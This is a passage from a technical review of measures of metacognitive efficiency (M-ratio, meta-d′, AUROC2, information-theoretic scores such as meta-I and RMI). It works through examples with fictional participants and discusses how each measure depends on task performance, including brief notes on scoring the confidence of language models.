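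Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single difficulty level, or scoring each level separately and averaging the results. Either method would give the correct answer of 0.5 in the example with easy and hard questions. However, scoring levels separately leaves fewer trials for each score, which is a serious problem for the M-ratio. Difficulty also can't be kept completely uniform, because people improve with practice, their attention wanders, and some faces or scenes are easier to recognise than others.

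Like the dependence on d′, this inflation doesn't matter to someone who only wants to catch errors. A psychologist who wants to measure how well people monitor their own decisions should remove it, because an onlooker who saw the contrast of each patch would give the same ratings.

### Monitoring of "yes" and "no" answers

Pooling "yes" and "no" answers can hide a difference between them. Suppose Gita and Hugo look for a faint patch that appears on half of 200 trials. Each answers "yes" 100 times and "no" 100 times, and is right 80 times with each answer.

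| | After "yes" | After "no" | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita, correct answers with high confidence | 64 of 80 | 48 of 80 | 112 of 160 |
| Gita, wrong answers with high confidence | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
| Gita, AUROC2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Hugo, correct answers with high confidence | 56 of 80 | 56 of 80 | 112 of 160 |
| Hugo, wrong answers with high confidence | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
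| Hugo, AUROC2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When Gita answers "no", her confidence is unrelated to whether she has missed a patch. If she were checking scans for tumours, rechecking her low-confidence "no" answers would find missed tumours no more often than rechecking "no" answers picked at random. For Hugo, rechecking the low-confidence answers would find them more often, because 12 of his 36 low-confidence "no" answers are wrong, compared with 20 of his 100 "no" answers overall.

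Real participants show a milder form of Gita's pattern. In *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020) had 35 people decide whether a striped patch was present (detection) and which way it tilted (discrimination). Performance was closely matched, with a d′ of 1.48 for detection and 1.50 for discrimination. In the detection task, AUROC2 was clearly higher after "yes" than after "no", but it did not differ in this way between the two tilt answers. Compared with the discrimination task, AUROC2 was significantly lower after "no" and higher, but not significantly so, after "yes".

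This may be because a visible patch is evidence that it is present, but nothing in the display is direct evidence of absence. To be confident in a "no", a person may have to judge whether they would have noticed the patch if it had been there. Mazor and colleagues suggest that differences in brain activity between the tasks may be consistent with this idea.

A simpler explanation is the unequal spread described at the start. If the evidence varies more on trials with a patch, the two bell curves overlap less on the "yes" side of the criterion. Maniscalco and Lau simulated this with a standard deviation on empty trials 0.7 times that on signal trials. When they fitted meta-d′ to each answer separately, it was 2.40 after "signal" answers and 1.05 after "no signal" answers, although the simulated observer used the same evidence for the answers and the ratings.

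They also simulated the opposite case, in which the bell curves had equal spread but confidence was noisy after one answer only. Meta-d′ was 0.78 after that answer and 2.00 after the other. A researcher who used these ratings to estimate the type 1 z-ROC slope, which compares the spread of evidence for the two kinds of stimulus, would get 0.75, even though the true slope was 1. So a researcher cannot tell from the estimated slope whether the difference between the answers comes from perception or from metacognition.

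Maniscalco and Lau apply the same caution to a study by Kanai and colleagues, who found that AUROC2 after "absent" answers was lower when they made a stimulus hard to see than when they distracted the participant. Kanai and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of failure to see the stimulus arise at different levels of processing. A change in d′, the criterion or the spread of the evidence could also have lowered AUROC2.

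A two-interval task avoids much of this difficulty. The participant sees a display with the patch and one without, in random order, and reports which came first. Every trial contains both kinds of display, so the evidence should be equally variable for both orders.

The choice of task can affect whether metacognitive efficiency in vision and memory appears related. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* tested whether people with high metacognitive efficiency in a visual task also have it in a memory task. The two were correlated when both tasks asked participants to choose between two alternatives. The correlation disappeared when one or both tasks used yes/no questions, and further analysis suggested that the "no" answers were responsible, especially in the memory task.

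Pooling the two answers causes this loss in an overall meta-d′ too. In another simulation by Maniscalco and Lau, the overall meta-d′ was 1.17, but separate fits gave 0.77 for one answer and 1.56 for the other. A researcher can calculate AUROC2 for each answer just as easily, though each score then uses fewer trials.

### What the M-ratio adds to a diagnosis

The M-ratio distinguishes Eli, who wastes evidence, from Dana, who lacks it, but it does not show how Eli wastes it. Suppose his evidence on a trial is x, and he reports high confidence if a noisy copy of it, x + n, exceeds a threshold t. He would give the same ratings if the copy were perfect but his threshold varied from trial to trial and lay at t − n, because x + n > t exactly when x > t − n. The same is true of a scale with more levels, as long as all the thresholds shift by the same amount on each trial.

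Eli may have imperfect access to his own evidence, which would be a failure of introspection, or he may apply the scale inconsistently, which clearer instructions might fix. No score calculated from the answers and ratings alone can distinguish these two cases.

The M-ratio can also change when metacognition does not. Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev (2018) found that it rises when sensory evidence becomes noisier. If confidence judgments add a fixed amount of noise, that noise makes up a smaller share of the total as sensory noise increases. Extra sensory noise therefore lowers d′ proportionally more than meta-d′, which raises the M-ratio.

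In *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, Guggenmos simulated metacognitive noise at two stages, when observers read out the evidence and when they report confidence. In both cases, the M-ratio again varied with task performance even though the amount of noise was fixed. Models of this kind are designed to estimate the noise directly, but they do not necessarily show at which stage it arises. In the reviews published with the paper, reviewers noted that different versions of the model performed similarly on real data, and asked whether such a flexible framework can support general conclusions.

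Researchers had valued the M-ratio because it seemed to control for d′, the type 1 criterion and the confidence thresholds without assuming anything about how people form confidence. In *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*, Rausch and Hellmann (2023) simulated data from many models of confidence and calculated the M-ratio. For every model except one, the M-ratio changed with d′, the criterion or the thresholds in at least some settings.

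The exception is a model in which the observer draws a second sample of evidence for the confidence rating. This sample comes from a bell curve cut off at the criterion, so it always favours the answer already given, but it is otherwise independent of the first sample. Oddly, when the observer answers "right" to a right-tilted patch, average confidence would be the same whether the observer saw the tilt clearly or the first sample barely passed the criterion.

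A reported link between the M-ratio and a brain measure, for example, could therefore arise because the brain measure is related to task performance or to how people use the confidence scale. Rausch and Hellmann argue that a good measure of metacognition needs an explicit model of confidence that fits the data.

Goertz, Koblinger and Fiser (2024), in *New look at computing meta-d’ for confidence judgements*, assume that the observer adds noise to the evidence or removes noise from it between the answer and the rating. Under that assumption, the standard procedure for fitting meta-d′ is correct only when meta-d′ equals d′. At a d′ of 1.16, a true difference of 10% between the two can be estimated as 30%.

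Maniscalco and Lau's first simulation, described at the start, shows a gap in the same direction. The added noise doubled the variance of the evidence behind the ratings. On its own, that evidence would support a d′ of 2/√2, or 1.41, which is 71% of the original. The fitted meta-d′ was 1.07, or 53% of the original. The first percentage describes the noisy evidence and the second describes the ratings based on it, so an M-ratio of 0.53 does not mean that the evidence had lost 47% of its sensitivity.

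How much these objections matter in practice depends partly on how people form confidence. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch compared the model behind the M-ratio with ten others on data from 13 experiments. In every experiment, at least one of the others fitted better.

| Task | Best-fitting account of confidence |
|---|---|
| Tilt of briefly shown, masked patches; low-contrast patches; moving dots | Evidence for the answer combined with how reliable the evidence seems |
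| Length of lines | Separate evidence gathered alongside the decision |
| Number of dots | The same evidence that produced the answer |

Rausch concludes that the field's widespread reliance on the M-ratio is "misplaced". The comparison is good evidence that the model underlying the M-ratio is wrong in detail, but a model can fit worse than its rivals and still give a nearly correct ratio. Finding out how far the M-ratio is off would require simulating data from the best model for each task.

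Researchers also haven't agreed on a replacement. Shekhar (2023) fitted several models to three large experiments. A model in which metacognitive noise grows with the signal did best in two of them, and a model based on evidence for the chosen answer did best in the third. A model combining the noise model with one that uses visibility as an extra cue outperformed both in all three. Rausch found that this combined model or a simpler related model was best in several tasks, but not in those involving line lengths or numbers of dots.

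If visibility is a separate cue, it also helps explain why mixing easy and hard trials inflates scores. People can lower their confidence on every faint patch without having better access to the evidence behind any particular answer.

### The value of a benchmark

Maniscalco and Lau defend meta-d′ as a point of reference rather than an explanation. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the researcher has found that confidence falls short of what signal detection theory predicts, and can then look for the cause. AUROC2 has no such reference point. A score of 0.66 is the best Dana can do but well below the best Eli can do, and a researcher cannot tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

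AUROC2 assumes no particular distributions, so it correctly describes how well confidence ratings rank right answers above wrong ones even if every current model of confidence is wrong. This advantage doesn't make it a better measure of efficiency, because AUROC2 also changes with performance and thresholds.

The M-ratio is most defensible as a test of whether confidence is ideal. When the evidence distributions have equal spread and difficulty is constant, an observer who uses all the evidence has an M-ratio of 1, whatever the d′, criterion and confidence thresholds. The objections from Rausch and Hellmann and from Goertz and colleagues concern observers who fall short of the ideal. Comparing a group whose M-ratio is 0.6 with one whose M-ratio is 0.8 is therefore less secure than comparing either group with 1.

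Even comparing the M-ratio with 1 requires a suitable experiment. In the simulation with unequal spread, the observer added no noise to the ratings, but the standard fit gave a d′ of 1.7 and an overall meta-d′ of 1.47, for an M-ratio of 0.86. In the test with easy and hard questions, the M-ratio was about 2 for a participant with no insight at either level of difficulty. A two-interval task with only one level guards against both errors.

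## Measures that correct for performance without fitting meta-d′

Eli, who judges tilted patches with a d′ of 2, has an AUROC2 of 0.66. An ideal observer with the same d′ would score 0.80, and Eli's M-ratio of 0.5 reflects this shortfall. Researchers can also correct for his d′ without fitting meta-d′, by matching performance between participants, dividing AUROC2 by its expected value, measuring the information in the confidence ratings, or fitting a model of how confidence arises.

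### Matching performance by design

Dana also has an AUROC2 of 0.66, but her d′ is only 1 and her confidence is ideal. If an experimenter raises the contrast of her patches until her d′ is 2, her AUROC2 rises to 0.80, while Eli's stays at 0.66. The two areas now show the difference in efficiency. Katyal and Fleming advise anyone who uses AUROC2 to match performance carefully between people or conditions.

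Before meta-d′ existed, Fleming and colleagues used a staircase to hold performance on a visual task nearly constant in *Relating introspective accuracy to individual differences in brain structure* (2010). They found that people with a higher AUROC2 tended to have more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Differences in visual skill could not easily explain the correlation, because everyone performed about equally well.

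However, a staircase inflates AUROC2 by changing the difficulty, as described earlier, and the level of performance at which it settles limits how far apart people's scores can be. The common rule of raising the difficulty after two correct answers in a row settles at 71% correct, where even an ideal observer's AUROC2 is only 0.67. If Eli's M-ratio stayed at 0.5, he would score 0.59, and the gap between him and an ideal observer would shrink from 0.14 to less than 0.09. Requiring three correct answers in a row gives about 79% correct and a gap of 0.12, so it is better to match people at a fairly high level of performance.

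Matching is also impossible for many tasks. An experimenter can change the contrast of a patch but not the difficulty of a trivia question, and choosing different questions for each participant may change what the test measures.

### Dividing the area by its expected value

Rahnev developed a correction that can be applied after data collection. The researcher calculates AUROC2 from the ratings and divides it by the value that signal detection theory predicts from the participant's d′ and criterion. This gives the AUC2-Ratio, which for Eli is 0.66/0.80 = 0.83.

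The expected value should be calculated for the rating scale the participant used. Farah has the same d′ and AUROC2 as Eli but only two confidence levels, and she uses all her evidence. An ideal observer with her two levels would also score 0.66, so her ratio should be 1. Dividing by 0.80, the value for a continuous scale, would wrongly give her the same ratio as Eli, 0.83.

Eli's 0.83 sounds like a small shortfall, but random ratings would still give 0.50/0.80 = 0.63. Subtracting 0.5 from both areas before dividing fixes the lower end of the scale at zero:

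chance-corrected ratio = (observed AUROC2 − 0.5)/(expected AUROC2 − 0.5)

For Eli this is 0.161/0.300 = 0.54, close to his M-ratio. The table shows how both versions change with d′ for unbiased observers with a continuous scale:

| d′ | AUC2-Ratio, random ratings | AUC2-Ratio, M-ratio of 0.5 | Chance-corrected ratio, M-ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
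| 2 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

With the M-ratio fixed, the AUC2-Ratio falls as the task gets easier. Rahnev's human data showed the same slight overcorrection. The chance-corrected version stays near 0.5 but rises slightly with d′.

Chance correction brings back the instability of the M-ratio, because the expected area approaches 0.5 as d′ approaches zero. With the standard errors worked out earlier for 600 trials and a d′ of 0.4, an ideal observer's chance-corrected ratio would be 1 ± 0.4. The AUC2-Ratio would be 1 ± 0.05, but at that d′ its values for ideal confidence and random ratings differ by only 0.12, so the error is still more than 40% of the range.

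This trade-off is general. A score that runs from 0 for random confidence to 1 for ideal confidence has to divide by the distance between the two, which approaches zero on a hard task. A score that avoids the small denominator has a range that shrinks instead. The range also shrinks when the expected area is subtracted from the observed one. Eli's difference is −0.14, but at a d′ of 0.4 an equally efficient person would get −0.03, and even random ratings would give only −0.07.

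The *metasignal* package (2026) calculates the ratio and difference versions, along with Rahnev's other measures, from each trial's stimulus, answer and confidence rating. The expected values come from an ideal observer model that assumes normal distributions with equal variance, so the corrected scores depend on distributional assumptions that AUROC2 does not require.

Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, derive a limit that requires only the share of correct answers, p. It applies to tasks with two equally common stimuli, as long as participants always give the answer they think more likely. Their limit on the type 2 hit rate at each false-alarm rate implies that

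AUROC2 ≤ 1 − (1 − p)/(2p)

Carla, who either knows an answer or guesses, reaches this limit on both of her two-choice tests, scoring 0.88 at 80% correct and 0.67 at 60%. Eli answers 84% correctly, so his limit is 0.91. An ideal observer with his d′ would score only 0.80, because evidence that follows bell curves separates good answers from guesses less sharply than Carla's knowledge does. The best possible score therefore depends on the kind of evidence as well as on accuracy.

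### Measuring the information in the ratings

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, introduced meta-I, which measures how much the confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If a share p of answers is correct, the uncertainty before seeing the ratings is the entropy

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of accuracy is 1 bit when half the answers are correct and 0 when all or none are. Meta-I is this entropy over all answers minus the average entropy within the confidence levels, weighted by how often each level occurs.

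Ana, from the opening example, got 80 of 100 questions right, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. She got 70 of her 75 high-confidence answers right, so the entropy in that group is 0.35 bits. She got 10 of her 25 low-confidence answers right, which gives 0.97 bits. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.51 bits, so her meta-I is 0.72 − 0.51 = 0.21 bits. Ben was right 80% of the time at both confidence levels, so his meta-I is zero.

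The calculation does not require bell curves or d′. It also does not depend on the order of the ratings. If Ana swapped her "high" and "low" ratings, her AUROC2 would fall from 0.81 to 0.19, but her meta-I would still be 0.21. Because such scores do not show whether a person labels their confidence appropriately, Meyen and colleagues suggest treating them as a measure of the potential for metacognition.

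Meta-I can increase when people have more confidence levels to choose from, provided they use them well. Dayan grouped the nearly continuous ratings from the 20 people in Shekhar and Rahnev's experiment into two to ten levels, placing the boundaries to give each person close to the highest possible meta-I. Average meta-I rose with the number of levels, most at the lowest contrast.

Chance inflates measured meta-I, because even random ratings differ somewhat between right and wrong answers in a finite sample. The average error for uninformative ratings is about (levels − 1)/(2 × trials × ln 2) bits. With eight levels and 100 trials this is 0.05 bits, as much as the meta-I of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. Researchers can estimate this error and subtract it. To do this, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times, and Meyen and colleagues simulated new datasets from the observed frequencies.

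### Whether dividing by entropy removes the dependence on d′

When a person is nearly always right, there is little uncertainty about their correctness for their confidence to reduce. Dividing meta-I by the entropy of correctness adjusts for this and gives Ana 0.21/0.72 = 0.30. Cacioli used this normalised form for language models.

Suppose the share of correct answers changed while Ana's type 2 hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same. Her meta-I would be 0.31 bits at 50% correct, 0.21 bits at 80% and 0.07 bits at 95%. Divided by entropy, these values would become 0.31, 0.30 and 0.24, so division removes most of the effect of the share of correct answers. AUROC2 would be 0.81 in all three cases.

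A change in d′ also changes how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, and dividing by entropy does not correct for that. Dayan describes another normalisation, which divides by the meta-I of an ideal observer with the same d′. Meyen and colleagues divide by the largest meta-I possible at the same accuracy, H(p) − 2(1 − p) for a two-choice task, and call the result relative metainformation (RMI). The table gives each score for Eli and for unbiased ideal observers, all with continuous ratings:

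| Score | Eli, d′ = 2 | Ideal, d′ = 1 (Dana) | Ideal, d′ = 2 | Ideal, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-I, in bits | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Divided by entropy | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Divided by the ideal observer's meta-I | 0.28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMI | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Dividing meta-I by entropy makes it depend more strongly on d′ at high performance. As d′ increases from 2 to 3, an ideal observer's meta-I stays almost the same, but the normalised score rises from 0.19 to 0.32. The normalised score also hardly distinguishes Dana, whose confidence is ideal, from Eli, whose confidence is not. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this normalisation and warns against treating it as fully independent of accuracy.

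The correction also makes little difference when accuracies are similar. Cacioli's four models got between 48% and 63% of the TriviaQA questions right, so their entropies were all between 0.95 and 1 bit. Dividing by such similar numbers could hardly change the models' ranking.

Dividing by the ideal observer's meta-I removes the dependence on d′ for ideal observers. The resulting ratio is on a different scale from the M-ratio because information grows roughly with the square of sensitivity when the signal is weak, so Eli's score is 0.28 instead of 0.5. Dayan acknowledges that this ratio, like the M-ratio, can become extremely large when d′ is very low.

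RMI is 1 for Carla on both of her two-choice tests, so it corrects fully for difficulty if people either know an answer or guess. But for an ideal observer with perfect insight, whose evidence follows bell curves, it more than doubles as the task gets easier, from 0.19 at a d′ of 1 to 0.52 at a d′ of 3. Meyen and colleagues recognise this and advise reading RMI together with accuracy. *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, a conference abstract by Meyen, Göppert and Franz, overstates the correction when it says that the measure disentangles the two kinds of performance.

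Conversely, Meyen and colleagues found in simulations that the M-ratio is fairly stable when evidence is normally distributed but changes with accuracy when people either know the answer or guess. To correct for performance, a researcher has to decide what equally good insight would look like at another level of difficulty, and the answer differs between these two kinds of evidence.

### Comparisons with the M-ratio on human data

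Dayan compared the scores in the same 20 people at three levels of contrast. Meta-I divided by the ideal observer's value was closely related to the M-ratio across the 60 combinations of person and contrast, and it made the three contrasts about as comparable as the M-ratio did. The two scores diverged in simulations where the observer received good new evidence after answering. One such observer, with a d′ of 1, had an M-ratio of 4.5 and a meta-I 12 times the ideal observer's. Dayan considers entropy the better divisor in that situation, because the evidence behind the answer is no longer a sensible basis for judging the confidence rating. Dividing by entropy shows that confidence removed 70% of the uncertainty in this example.

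In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) asked 140 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same face and to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Half completed 336 trials of an easier test, and the other half completed 160 trials of a harder one. Fitousi used three information scores. One, meta-U, is meant to equal meta-I in two-choice tasks. The other two measure how far apart the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers are.

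| Test | Average d′ | Average M-ratio (standard deviation) | Average meta-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 2.51 | 1.44 (0.66) | 0.22 bits |
| Harder | 1.01 | 2.83 (3.25) | 0.37 bits |

All the scores correlated with each other, with coefficients of at least 0.53 on the easier test and at least 0.68 on the harder one. Fitousi concludes that they all measure metacognitive efficiency. The correlations are weak evidence for that, because every score came from the same ratings and would be higher for anyone whose confidence was more informative. An uncorrected score would probably have correlated with the others too. Fitousi leaves open how much the information scores depend on task performance.

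The average of 0.37 bits is also surprisingly high. Meyen and colleagues showed that meta-I in a two-choice task with equally common stimuli can't exceed 0.32 bits at any accuracy if people always give the answer they think more likely. Many participants, who had to answer quickly, may have realised their mistakes afterwards. If they didn't, meta-U was not measuring the same quantity as meta-I.

Fitousi also generalises meta-I to tasks with more than two options, but gives two formulas that are not equivalent. For someone who is always right about two equally common stimuli and always reports the same confidence, meta-I should be 0 bits. The formula H(answer | stimulus) − H(answer | stimulus, confidence) gives this result, but H(answer) + H(confidence, stimulus) − H(stimulus, answer, confidence) gives 1 bit, which comes entirely from task performance. Researchers who only want to measure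 how well confidence predicts correctness can avoid the problem by using Dayan's original definition, which works for any number of options.

In their 2026 conference abstract, *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen plan a fuller comparison that will apply Rahnev's tests of precision, reliability and dependence on performance to the information measures. The abstract gives no results.

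### Fitting a model of how confidence arises

A process model describes each step from the evidence to the confidence rating, including where information gets lost. In the simplest version, which Maniscalco and Lau simulated, the observer rates confidence from a noisier copy of the evidence. For Eli, the added noise would have to be slightly larger than the noise already in the evidence.

Shekhar and Rahnev instead put the noise in the confidence thresholds and model the answer with ordinary signal detection theory. Gaussian noise would sometimes push a confidence threshold past the decision criterion, which makes no sense, so they draw the distance between each threshold and the criterion from a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values. This also makes high thresholds vary more than low ones. The meta-noise parameter measures this variation and is zero for an ideal observer.

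The model fitted the data better than a version with bell-shaped noise or one with no noise. It also explained why participants' ROC curves bent downwards in z-coordinates, where the standard model predicts straight lines. Estimates of meta-noise did not depend on task difficulty or on the tendency to report high confidence.

Meta-uncertainty comes from the CASANDRE model, which Boundy-Singer and colleagues presented in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate* (2023). In this model, the observer divides the distance of the evidence from the criterion by an estimate of their own sensory noise, so the same distance gives more confidence when the estimated noise is smaller. Meta-uncertainty measures how much this estimate varies from trial to trial. It was the least precise score in Rahnev's comparison.

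Eli's d′ and AUROC2 are not enough to calculate either parameter. A researcher needs the count of each rating for each combination of stimulus and answer, preferably with several confidence levels and many trials. Shekhar and Rahnev collected 2,800 trials per person. Process models also work poorly when the task is very hard. At a d′ of zero, right and wrong answers have the same distribution of ratings however noisy the thresholds are, so the data provide almost no information about the noise.

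### Which correction suits which data

All of these options are available in a two-choice task. If the experimenter can control difficulty, matching everyone at around 80% correct and comparing AUROC2 requires the fewest assumptions. Otherwise, the chance-corrected ratio is a useful check on the M-ratio because it uses the same benchmark but is simpler to calculate. Meta-noise is worth estimating when there are thousands of trials. A low d′ is a problem for all of them.

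For questions with more than two options, the expected area and the process models described here are not directly available, because they assume a choice between two stimuli. Meta-I is, but the meaning of dividing by entropy depends on how often guesses succeed. Suppose someone either knows the answer or guesses, can always tell which, and gets 70% right:

| Type of question | Share of the entropy that this person's confidence removes |
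|---|---|
| Two options | 0.32 |
| Four options | 0.63 |
| Open-ended, where guesses never succeed | 1 |

Scores divided by entropy are not comparable between two-option and four-option tests, even at the same accuracy. Meyen and colleagues have extended their limits to any number of options, but the extension assumes that participants state a probability for every option, and in most tests they aren't asked to.

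Entropy is the most reasonable divisor for open-ended questions, because perfect insight could then remove all the uncertainty. The normalised score still does not measure how much of the evidence behind the answers went into the confidence ratings, since there is no ideal observer to compare with. Researchers should report accuracy and AUROC2 next to the normalised score, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* does, so readers can see whether two models with different scores also differ in accuracy.
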